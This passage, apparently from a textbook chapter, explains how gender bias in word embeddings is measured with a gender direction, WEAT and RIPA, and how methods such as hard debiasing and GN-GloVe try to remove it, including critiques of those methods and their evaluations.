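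Overall accuracy can also hide differences between vector comparisons and human judgments. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) used BERT vectors to decide which of two stories was analogous to a third. This worked for 78 percent of the problems, not far below people's 84.7 percent. But across the 18 problems, how clearly the vectors separated the two stories did not correlate with how many people answered correctly.

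*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison by prompting. Six language models were given 846 analogy problems that people had already completed in an earlier study. Each model answered every problem 40 times, across four wordings. Human raters then scored how well each completed analogy preserved the relation, from 1 to 7. On average, five of the six models scored higher than people, by at most 0.18 points (GPT-5-mini), and Qwen3-32B scored about the same as people.

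People's most common answers were as good as the models'. The gap came from many weak answers, each given by only a few people. But the models also produced some completions that no person had offered. For enigma : puzzlement :: explosion : ?, they gave "shock", which raters scored 6.38, compared with 5.62 for "chaos", the best human answer.

Liu and colleagues also represented the answers as GloVe vectors. The models' answers fit the parallelogram better than people's did, and answers that fit better tended to be rated higher, even among the most common answers. Earlier work had found that similarity to the third word, a measure much like Linzen's ONLY-B baseline, explained the answers people produce better than the parallelogram did. The parallelogram seems to describe how people judge analogies better than how they produce them. When the team adjusted GloVe to make its parallelograms more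 exact, GloVe also predicted the ratings better.

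## Measuring gender bias with a direction or an association test

The offset from "man" to "woman" can also serve as a scale. If "nurse" lies further along it than "surgeon", nursing is more closely associated with women in the text used to train the vectors. Two procedures from 2016 measure such associations. One estimates a gender direction from several pairs of words and projects other words onto it. The other, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares average cosines between groups of words without estimating a direction.

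Counting phrases would be misleading. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" occurs several times as often as "female nurse", presumably because writers leave out what readers already assume. A word's vector depends on all the words that occur near it, and the vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male".

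### Estimating the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues used word2vec vectors trained on Google News and scaled them all to length 1. They didn't trust any single pair of words to represent gender. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and one can grandfather a regulation but not grandmother it. So they took ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. If d_i is the offset of pair i, the gender direction is the vector of length 1 that has the largest total squared dot product with the ten offsets:

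$$g=\operatorname*{argmax}_{\|u\|=1}\;\sum_{i=1}^{10}(d_i\cdot u)^2$$

This direction is the top principal component of the offsets. It accounted for most of their variation, while ten random vectors have no component that stands out. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, repeated the analysis with similar pairs and found that the first component accounted for about 48 percent of the variation and the first five for nearly 80 percent. One direction therefore dominates, but much of the difference between "she" and "he" or "gal" and "guy" lies outside it.

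Applying standard principal component analysis to the offsets can give the wrong direction, because it first subtracts their average, which is what they have in common. For example, the formula above gives the direction (1, 0) for the offsets (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Subtracting their average leaves (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2), whose top component is (0, 1), the direction in which the two pairs differ. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoid this by centring each pair on its own midpoint.

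To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers in the United States for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". They then sorted each word by whether it was closer to the female or the male word of a pair. Using she–he, they sorted 92 percent of the definitional words and 89 percent of the stereotypical ones correctly. Accuracy was only 75 percent for definitional words with Mary–John and for stereotypical words with female–male, so the choice of pair matters even for obvious cases.

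### Direct and indirect bias

Direct bias is the average overlap between the gender direction and a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

The absolute value keeps "nurse" and "captain" from cancelling each other out. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, each word counts in proportion to its overlap, and with c = 0, any nonzero overlap counts as 1. The paper notes that choosing which words belong in N is partly subjective.

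Direct bias was 0.08 for 327 occupations with c = 1. Two random directions in a 300-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so much of this value could arise without any gender bias. The order of the occupations along the she–he offset is more informative. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male end.

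Ten crowd workers rated how stereotypical each occupation was, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the projections. This comparison used the she–he offset alone, not the top component of the ten pairs. GloVe vectors trained on web text ordered the occupations in much the same way, with a rank correlation of 0.81, so the ordering isn't specific to word2vec or to news text.

The order of words along the gender direction is safer to interpret than the sign of their projections. The word "male" falls on the female side, though not as far along as "female", so a projection of zero does not reliably indicate neutrality. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that the position of "male" reflects phrases such as "male nurse".

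Gender can also affect the similarity between two words that are both supposed to be neutral, such as "receptionist" and "softball". Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias. They remove the part of each vector that lies along g and calculate how much the cosine drops, as a share of its original value:

$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w\cdot v}$$

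Here w_⊥ is what remains of w after the subtraction. Suppose the first coordinate is gender, w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Their cosine is 0.744. Without the first coordinate it is 0.6, so β is (0.744 − 0.6)/0.744, or 19 percent.

Among the occupations closer to "softball" than to "football", β with "softball" was 67 percent for "receptionist", 35 percent for "waitress" and −1 percent for "pitcher". This matches common sense, since pitchers play softball. But Bolukbasi and colleagues had no independent measure of how much of a similarity is due to gender, so they could check these figures only by looking at examples. The formula also counts only the component along g as gender, and it divides by the two words' cosine, which can be close to zero.

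### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words as fast as they can. They are quicker when flowers share a response with pleasant words than when insects do. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) replaced reaction times with cosines. *Science* published a version in 2017.

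The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as mathematics and arts, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female terms. The association of a single word w is

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size takes the average association of the words in X, written s̄_X, subtracts the average for Y, and divides by σ, the standard deviation of the association over all target words:

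$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here is an example with invented cosines and two words in each target set:

| Word | Mean cosine with male terms | Mean cosine with female terms | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| algebra | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| geometry | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| poetry | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| dance | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.05 |

The mathematics words have an average association of 0.05 and the arts words −0.03, a difference of 0.08. The standard deviation of the four associations is 0.045, so d is about 1.8, and its largest possible value is 2.

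The permutation test measures how often a random division of the same words would give a bigger difference. Its statistic is the sum of s over X minus the sum over Y, here 0.10 − (−0.06) = 0.16. Four words can form two labelled pairs in six ways, and the other five give 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.16. None is larger than 0.16, so the formula returns p = 0. But with only six divisions, the observed one would rank first by chance one time in six. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 divisions, so a low p-value is stronger evidence.

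If all four associations were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.8. The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so it can be large even when every difference in cosine is tiny.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. These are some of their results, next to those of the psychological studies:

| Association | d, people | d, GloVe |
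|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male terms with science, female terms with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The results support associations in the same direction for people and GloVe, but the two columns are not on the same scale. For people, d depends on how much individuals differ, and for GloVe it depends on how much words differ, so GloVe's d of 1.81 doesn't show that the vectors are more biased about careers than people are.

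A version of the association test for single words divides s(w, A, B) by the standard deviation of w's cosines with all the attribute words. For 50 occupations, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women among American workers in 2015. For first names that both men and women have, its correlation with the share of women among people with the name was 0.84. The correlation with employment is good evidence that the score reflects something outside the vectors, but it also means that a high score may reflect who does a job rather than what people think about it.

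### Bias as the finding

These associations are a defect for anyone building a search engine, but historians can use them as data. James Zou, who worked on the 2016 gender direction paper, told Stanford News in 2018 that instead of removing stereotypes, one could use embeddings "as a historical lens".

He was describing Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*. They used a separate set of vectors for each decade of the twentieth century, trained on American books and other texts. They averaged 20 words such as "he", "son" and "uncle" into one vector for men, did the same for women, and compared the distances from a list M of occupations or adjectives:

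$$\sum_{w\in M}\big(\|w-v_{\text{men}}\|-\|w-v_{\text{women}}\|\big)$$

A positive total means that the words are closer to women.

In vectors trained on Google News, this score accounted for 46 percent of the variation in the share of women across occupations. The relation was also stable over time, with a score of −0.05 corresponding to a workforce that was about 12 percent women in every decade from 1910 to 1990. Without this stability, a change in the score could just mean that the scale had shifted. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved towards zero as women entered more occupations.

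Garg and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of stereotypes from that of employment. For occupations that crowd workers had rated for gender stereotypes, the ratings accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the vectors' bias, and employment for 41 percent. In a regression with both, only the ratings remained significant. So the vectors reflect what people believe about an occupation, not only who works in it. But the ratings date from the 2010s, and no comparable test is possible for most of the century.

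Psychologists had asked people in 1977 and 1990 which adjectives they associated with men or women, and the word vectors for those decades agreed significantly with the answers. Words for intelligence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful", moved closer to words for women over time, especially after the 1960s, while words for appearance showed no significant trend. Garg and colleagues also correlated the adjective scores of every pair of decades and found the sharpest change between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. They take this as evidence that the movement changed how women were portrayed, but they also describe the work as exploratory, and the timing of the change can't establish its cause.

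Researchers still use static vectors in this way. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Increasingly separate spheres?*, studied how *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote about women from 1990 to 2023. They selected 125,532 articles by keyword and trained new vectors for every year. They averaged each word's vectors from word2vec and FastText. FastText also uses the characters within a word, which suits Chinese compounds. From the late 1990s, and more strongly in the 2010s, words for women moved away from vocabulary for public roles. Their association with domestic roles stayed strong and fairly stable.

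A contextual model trained on a mixture of sources would be a poor substitute here, because the question is about one newspaper in one year. Other groups have applied the tests to other languages. Mourad, Abu Salem and Elbassuoni (2025), in *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings*, adapted WEAT and direct bias to occupations in Arabic news and Wikipedia. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied WEAT to 82 language editions of Wikipedia, using translations of the psychologists' word lists.

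### How "homemaker" became the answer

The analogy in the 2016 paper's title became better known than any of the paper's measurements. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) repeated the query on the Google News vectors with and without the rule that prevents words in the query from being returned as the answer.

| Question | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
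| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |

An unbiased answer to the doctor question would arguably be "doctor". Nissim and colleagues conclude that it is unfair to call vectors biased for not returning a word that the program excludes.

But the right-hand column doesn't show that the vectors are neutral, because without the rule the search usually returns one of the question words, whatever the question. This happened in 98 percent of Linzen's cases, and Nissim and colleagues themselves got man : king :: woman : king. That answer isn't evidence that kings can be women, and getting "doctor" back isn't evidence of equality between male and female doctors either, so neither version of the query is a sound test of bias.

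Bolukbasi and colleagues note in their appendix that the closest word is often the starting word, and they designed a different search for their main results. It takes only "she" and "he" as input and looks for pairs of words whose offset is nearly parallel to she–he and no longer than a limit of δ = 1. At least five of the ten crowd workers judged 29 of the top 150 pairs to be stereotypes, including nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry, and 72 to be appropriate, such as queen–king. The example in the paper's title came from the standard formula. This search couldn't have produced it, because "computer programmer" was too rare to be in the vocabulary they used.

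This search reduces the experimenter's freedom but doesn't remove it. Nissim and colleagues used it to complete man : doctor :: woman : ? with different settings. With the original vocabulary limit of 50,000 words, δ = 0.8 gave "doctors", 0.9 gave "nurse" and 1.0 gave "midwife". With 100,000 words, the answer was "gynecologist" at every value they tried. That answer is hard to classify, since it may reflect who gynecologists treat.

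Selective reporting is a further risk. In a 2019 paper, Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but they had accidentally run the query in reverse. They had found the stereotype by looking down the list of answers to that reversed query, and they corrected the mistake in later versions. Nissim and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the tenth answer also print the nine before it.

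They don't dispute that word vectors contain human biases. Their criticism applies to analogies, and neither the projections nor WEAT use an analogy search.

### How the choice of words affects WEAT

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) argues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. One of its arguments concerns word frequency. Suppose that a word vector of length 1 has a dot product of 0.6 with each of two attribute vectors, of lengths 2 and 3. The cosines are 0.3 and 0.2, so WEAT finds an association of 0.1 although the dot products are equal. In theory, a vector's length depends on the word's frequency, so WEAT would be fair only if the attribute words were equally frequent.

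This may not matter much in practice. Arora and colleagues found that the link between length and frequency was much weaker in word2vec and GloVe than their theory predicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that gendered words usually have a counterpart of similar frequency, but they expect more trouble with looser sets, such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

Their other argument uses sets of one word each. The difference between two associations is then always exactly twice their standard deviation, so d is 2 or −2 however small the difference is. By choosing the attribute words, one can get either sign:

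| Target words | Attribute words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | "door" more male, d = 2 |
| door, curtain | woman, man | "door" more female, d = 2 |

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe both results as highly significant, with p = 0. But two words can be divided in only two ways, so the formula can return only 0 or 0.5. The example shows that WEAT is meaningless with single words. We can conclude less from it about the original tests, whose gender comparisons had eight words in every set.

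Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had also taken a precaution against this kind of manipulation. They took all their word lists from the psychological studies and only deleted some names that were too rare. They repeated all their tests on word2vec and again found significant effects. Nobody had chosen the lists to produce a result in GloVe, though this doesn't prove that the lists are good.

Some later authors have accepted the criticism in full. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises treating WEAT results with caution because of the proof that they are too high. This overstates the scope of the proof, which covers only idealised vectors and single-word sets.

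### A measure tied to word counts

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose an alternative, the relational inner product association (RIPA). It is the dot product of a word's vector with the gender direction, without scaling the word's vector to length 1. For a direction defined by one pair, x and y, and under idealised assumptions about skip-gram,

$$\text{RIPA}(w)=\frac{w\cdot(x-y)}{\|x-y\|}\;\propto\;\log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p(w\mid y)}$$

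The right-hand side is the log ratio that the derivation from word counts gave for a gender offset, namely how much more often w occurs near one word than near the other. That makes it possible to compare the bias in the vectors with the bias in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaging over ten gender pairs:

| Words | Average strength in the text | Average strength in the vectors |
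|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" (164) | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" (68) | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Chosen at random from the rest (200) | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Skip-gram left ordinary words about as gendered as they were in the text, but it exaggerated the gender association of words that were already stereotyped. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to shared contexts, because training vectors with few coordinates draws together words that share many neighbours, even if they seldom occur next to each other. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the figures for the text depend on two constants that the researchers had to estimate.

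RIPA has no significance test. Whether an association is due to chance depends on how often the words occurred together, and the vectors don't record that. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider WEAT's p-values misleading for the same reason.

They also expected RIPA to be robust, so that replacing man–woman with king–queen would make a negligible difference. This holds only if the offsets are the same, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that they aren't parallel. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) uses RIPA with all pairings of its female and male words and reports that the choice of pair can change the scores significantly. Some of those pairings were presumably mismatched, which made this a harder test than RIPA's inventors intended. The paper therefore gives the minimum, median and maximum over all pairs, which is more informative than a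 single score.

### Where the measures agree

The most dependable result is the ranking of many occupations by gender. Word2vec and GloVe give similar rankings with either the she–he offset or the WEAT score for single words, and the single-word WEAT scores from the two sets of vectors had a correlation of 0.88. Garg and colleagues found that replacing distances with cosines hardly changed their scores, with a correlation of 0.998 for occupations in Google News. They also got nearly the same result when they kept only professional occupations. Most importantly, the ranking agrees with employment figures and crowd ratings, which don't depend on the choice of vectors.

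Scores for individual words are much less stable. In the historical vectors, "hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but outside the top hundred in 1990, while "emotional" rose. In the Google News vectors, however, "hysterical" scores as more female than "emotional". Garg and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the rank of a single word.

The size and significance of a WEAT effect also depend on how the vectors are spread out. If the vectors vary much more in a few directions than in others, those directions dominate every cosine. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, rescaled the vectors of seven models, two of them static, so that they varied equally in all directions. More than 30 percent of the 70 test results gained or lost significance, and effects moved both up and down, which fits poorly with the idea that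 WEAT always overestimates. But rescaling is also a methodological choice, and there is no true value of bias to check it against. Rescaling improved scores on tests of word similarity mainly for the models whose vectors were most unevenly spread.

Direct bias and WEAT can also give different results for the same vectors. When Kresin and colleagues removed the top gender component from GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors, direct bias fell almost to zero in all three. The WEAT score changed more slowly and irregularly, and removing further components sometimes raised it again. Direct bias measures only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen direction, while WEAT compares whole vectors, so the WEAT effect can still be large when direct bias is zero.

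## Projecting out the gender direction and checking what is left

If gender corresponds to a direction among word vectors, an obvious way to remove a stereotype is to subtract each word's component along that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this in the 2016 paper where they estimated the direction, and called the method hard debiasing. It reduces the direct bias of the treated words to zero. But *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a classifier could still tell words that had leaned male from those that had leaned female almost 90 percent of the time.

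### Neutralize, then equalize

Once the gender direction g is known, hard debiasing has two steps. The first, neutralize, applies to every word that isn't gendered by definition, such as "nurse":

$$w\leftarrow\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

The numerator subtracts the component along g, and the division restores the vector's length to 1.

A neutralized word can still be closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words keep their gender components but also differ in other ways. Suppose the first coordinate is gender, with female words negative, and the vectors are (−0.6, 0.8, 0) for "grandmother", (0.6, 0, 0.8) for "grandfather" and (0, 0.8, 0.6) for "babysit" after neutralizing. "Babysit" has no gender component, but its dot product is 0.64 with "grandmother" and 0.48 with "grandfather".

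The second step, equalize, makes the two words of a pair identical except for gender. If μ is the average of the pair and ν = μ − (μ·g)g is that average without its gender component, each word of the pair becomes

$$w\leftarrow\nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{(w\cdot g-\mu\cdot g)\,g}{|w\cdot g-\mu\cdot g|}$$

The fraction is either g or −g, and the square root gives the result a length of 1. In the example, ν is (0, 0.4, 0.4), so grandmother becomes (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and grandfather becomes (0.82, 0.4, 0.4). "Babysit" now has a dot product of 0.56 with both. Every neutralized word has equal dot products with the two words, because they differ only along g, where neutralized words have a component of zero.

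The formula subtracts μ·g because both words of a pair can lie on the same side of zero, as "male" and "female" do. Without this subtraction, those two words would end up with the same vector.

Equalizing also removes differences that an application may need, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer version, which removed fewer stereotypes. It shrinks the gender components of neutral words while trying to preserve the dot products between all words.

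### Choosing the words and judging the result

Someone has to decide which words are gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218 such words from a vocabulary of 26,377. They then trained a linear classifier on this list and used it to find more among the 3 million entries of the Google News vectors, bringing the total to 6,449. The method treats all other words as neutral.

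Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the longer list includes "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". When they used this list for debiasing, 80.0 percent of the stereotyped analogies and only 16.5 percent of the appropriate ones survived among those that were strongly gendered, the opposite of what was intended. Their own rule uses two directions, one from definitional pairs such as man–woman and one from stereotyped pairs such as doctor–midwife, and neutralizes a word only if its component along the second is larger. With this rule, 36.7 percent of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9 percent of the appropriate ones survived. The projection was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of words to neutralize.

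The original evaluation, which instead measured bias in generated analogies, was more favourable. After debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their search for pairs parallel to she–he and asked crowd workers to judge the results. The share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 fell from 19 to 6 percent. For he : doctor :: she : ?, the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". Accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0 percent, and agreement with human ratings of word similarity barely changed.

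Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for indirect bias, the similarity between gender-neutral words that is due to gender. Before debiasing, the five occupations furthest towards "softball" and away from "football" included "receptionist", "waitress" and "registered nurse". After debiasing, those three were no longer in the top five, which now included "infielder" and "major leaguer", although "bookkeeper" remained. They called this result promising.

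### Reserving one coordinate for gender

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, wanted to avoid depending on a separate classifier to find the neutral words. They also wanted to keep gender information available for fields such as medicine, where it can matter. Their method, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors in which one coordinate is reserved for gender. If w^(g) is that coordinate and w^(a) the rest of the vector, training minimises

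$$J=J_{\text{GloVe}}-0.8\,\Big|\sum_{w\in M}w^{(g)}-\sum_{w\in F}w^{(g)}\Big|+0.8\sum_{w\in N}\big(v_g\cdot w^{(a)}\big)^2$$

The first term is the usual GloVe cost. The second rewards a large difference in the reserved coordinate between words that are by definition male (M) or female (F). The third penalises neutral words (N) for any component along v_g, the average offset between male and female words in the other coordinates. The program recalculates v_g at the start of each pass through the data. Users who want vectors without gender can then drop the reserved coordinate.

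The average size of the occupations' projections onto the he–she direction was 0.080 in GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in hard-debiased GloVe. But GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing definitions from stereotypes. Given four word pairs, such as waiter–waitress, doctor–nurse, dog–cat and cup–lid, it chose the definitional pair as the best match for he–she in 97.7 percent of 440 questions, compared with 80.2 percent for GloVe and 84.1 for hard-debiased GloVe. However, most of those definitional pairs had also served as training examples. On the 40 questions with unseen pairs, GN-GloVe scored 75 percent, GloVe 57.5 and hard-debiased GloVe 25.

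Zhao and colleagues also tested the vectors in a coreference system, a program that works out which noun a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", "he" refers to the CEO. With GloVe, the system scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on the same sentences with the pronoun's gender swapped. GN-GloVe reduced the gap to 20.5 points. Dropping its gender coordinate reduced the gap to 16.1, roughly half the original, and hard debiasing reduced it to 15.7.

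### Four occupations without the gender coordinate

A small example shows what deleting a direction leaves behind. Let the first coordinate be gender:

- nurse = (−0.4, 0.9, 0.1)
- receptionist = (−0.3, 0.8, 0.2)
- engineer = (0.4, 0.1, 0.9)
- mechanic = (0.3, 0.2, 0.8)

Deleting that coordinate leaves (0.9, 0.1) for nurse, (0.8, 0.2) for receptionist, (0.1, 0.9) for engineer and (0.2, 0.8) for mechanic. The cosines change as follows:

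| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, receptionist | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| engineer, mechanic | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| nurse, engineer | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| receptionist, mechanic | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The two groups are closer together than before, but still far apart. A linear classifier can separate them by subtracting the last coordinate from the middle one, which gives a positive number for nurse and receptionist and a negative number for engineer and mechanic. Anyone who knows that nurse used to be on the female side can then guess that receptionist was too.

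The measure of indirect bias from 2016 misses this, because the cosine between nurse and receptionist hardly changes.

In real vectors, projection changes the relations between neutral words even less. The dot product of two words after the subtraction is

$$w_\perp\cdot v_\perp=w\cdot v-(w\cdot g)(v\cdot g)$$

Occupation words in the Google News vectors have an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction. Projecting out that direction changes the dot product of two such words by 0.08 · 0.08, or about 0.006. Gonen and Goldberg therefore say that, almost by definition, most pairs of words keep their previous similarity.

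### Gonen and Goldberg's tests

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested hard-debiased word2vec and GN-GloVe, comparing each with vectors that had not been debiased. They removed the words that each method treats as gendered by definition, then labelled each remaining word male or female by its projection onto the he–she direction in the original vectors. Their tests all measure how much of this labelling remains in the debiased vectors.

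They used k-means clustering to divide the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups. K-means places two centres among the vectors, then repeatedly assigns each word to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its words, until nothing changes. It never uses the male and female labels, so if the groups match the old labels, gender was still associated with a major division among those words.

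After neutralization, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg therefore measured a word's bias as the percentage of its nearest neighbours that were originally male-biased, and correlated this with the word's original projection onto the gender direction. They repeated the calculation for the professions listed in the earlier papers.

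They trained a support vector machine classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. It used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved borders between classes. The two classes were equally large, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Test | word2vec | Hard-debiased word2vec | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, percent correct | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
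| Neighbours, correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbours of professions, correlation | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier, percent correct | 98.3 | 88.9 | 98.7 | 96.5 |

The last test used WEAT to compare male and female first names by their cosine similarity to stereotyped words. Gonen and Goldberg used names because the debiasing methods already handle words such as "girl" and "brother" well. All three associations remained significant. For hard-debiased word2vec, the p-values were 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for mathematics and arts, and 0.0467 for science and arts. For GN-GloVe, they were 0.00008, 0.0003 and 0.006.

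These p-values don't show how much the associations weakened. *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reported effect sizes (d) for hard-debiased word2vec, using the same kind of test. Hard debiasing clearly weakened the science and arts association, where d fell from 1.57 to 0.83, but had very little effect on career and family, where d fell from 1.89 to 1.80. For mathematics and arts, d fell from 1.82 to 1.57.

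### How stable the clusters are

The clustering test is the best known, but its results vary. For the top 500 words of each gender, Wang and colleagues found an accuracy of 74.3 percent in hard-debiased word2vec, compared with 92.5 percent in the original study. In hard-debiased GloVe, they found 62.1 percent. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) reported 99.9 percent both before and after hard debiasing in one set of Dutch vectors, but only 61.1 percent before debiasing in a Dutch FastText set.

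K-means splits words along their most prominent division, which may not be gender even if the vectors contain plenty of information about it, whereas a classifier is trained specifically to predict gender. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, ran both tests on hard-debiased GloVe. Clustering was 79.0 percent accurate, a linear classifier 92.5 percent, and a classifier with an RBF kernel 94.6 percent. A linear boundary therefore captured almost all the recoverable information, as in the example of the four occupations.

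This also makes it risky to treat low clustering accuracy as success. Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency distorts the estimated gender direction. When they doubled the number of sentences containing "boy" and retrained GloVe, the length of the boy–girl offset changed by 5.8 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for man–woman. Their method removes one further direction before hard debiasing, which lowers clustering accuracy in GloVe from 62.1 to 55.5 percent. But they chose this direction by testing the leading ones and keeping the one that lowered clustering accuracy most, using the same kind of word list as the final test. The effect size for career and family fell only from 1.55 to 1.53. In a coreference test, however, the gap between stereotyped and reversed sentences shrank from 19.7 to 7.7 points, so the extra step had some practical benefit.

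### Measuring a bias and containing it

Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. In the original vectors, a word's projection onto that direction and its neighbours both indicate whether it is stereotyped. Debiasing sets the projection to zero but leaves the neighbours mostly unchanged. The projection is therefore only one of several signs of the association, and a zero projection is not evidence that debiasing worked, because the method forces it to be zero.

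Gonen and Goldberg worry more about neutral words influencing one another than about analogies with "he" and "she". Suppose a company trains a program on past hiring decisions that favoured men. The program can learn to rank résumés higher for containing words common in men's résumés, without using any gendered words, and debiased vectors would still help it generalise from one such word to the next. Gonen and Goldberg didn't build such a program, so this harm is a concern that they haven't measured.

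Bolukbasi and colleagues had already defined indirect bias, listed reducing it among their goals, and warned that it is hard to separate from legitimate similarity. Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge this in a footnote, but object that the 2016 paper didn't measure how widespread indirect bias was before and after debiasing. The objection is fair, because the 2016 paper concluded from the softball example that hard debiasing significantly reduces indirect bias.

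### What the projection theorem covers

Ethayarajh and colleagues strengthened the case for projection by proving that, under certain conditions, it has the same effect as training on unbiased text. Let S be a list of word pairs such as man–woman, and let M be the table of co-occurrence values that the vectors reproduce, such as shifted PMI for skip-gram. They call a word w unbiased with respect to S if M has the same value for w and x as for w and y, for every pair (x, y) in S.

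1. If the vectors reproduce the table perfectly, the difference between the two values is w · (x′ − y′), where x′ and y′ are the output vectors of x and y.
2. If every output vector is the same multiple λ of the word's input vector, this difference equals λ w · (x − y).
3. Subtracting from w its projection onto the space spanned by all the offsets in S makes w · (x − y) zero for every pair. The two values in the table are then equal.

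Hard debiasing as Bolukbasi and colleagues ran it doesn't meet these conditions. It first scales the vectors to length 1, which changes the table the vectors reproduce. It also removes only the top component of the ten offsets, while the theorem requires removing everything they span, up to ten dimensions. And skip-gram fits its table only roughly.

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the listed pairs. Debiasing with man–woman does not make a word neutral between "policeman" and "policewoman" if their offset differs from the man–woman offset. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster the words.

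Adding the missing pairs might not break up the clusters, though. In the example of the four occupations, suppose that every gendered pair differs only in the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate makes all four occupations unbiased with respect to every pair, as the theorem requires, but nurse and receptionist still have a cosine of 0.99. Both results can be correct because the theorem concerns how a word relates to gendered words, while the clusters consist of relations between neutral words. There is also a limit to adding pairs, because 300 independent offsets span all 300 dimensions, and removing them would leave every vector at zero.

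### Stereotype or subject matter

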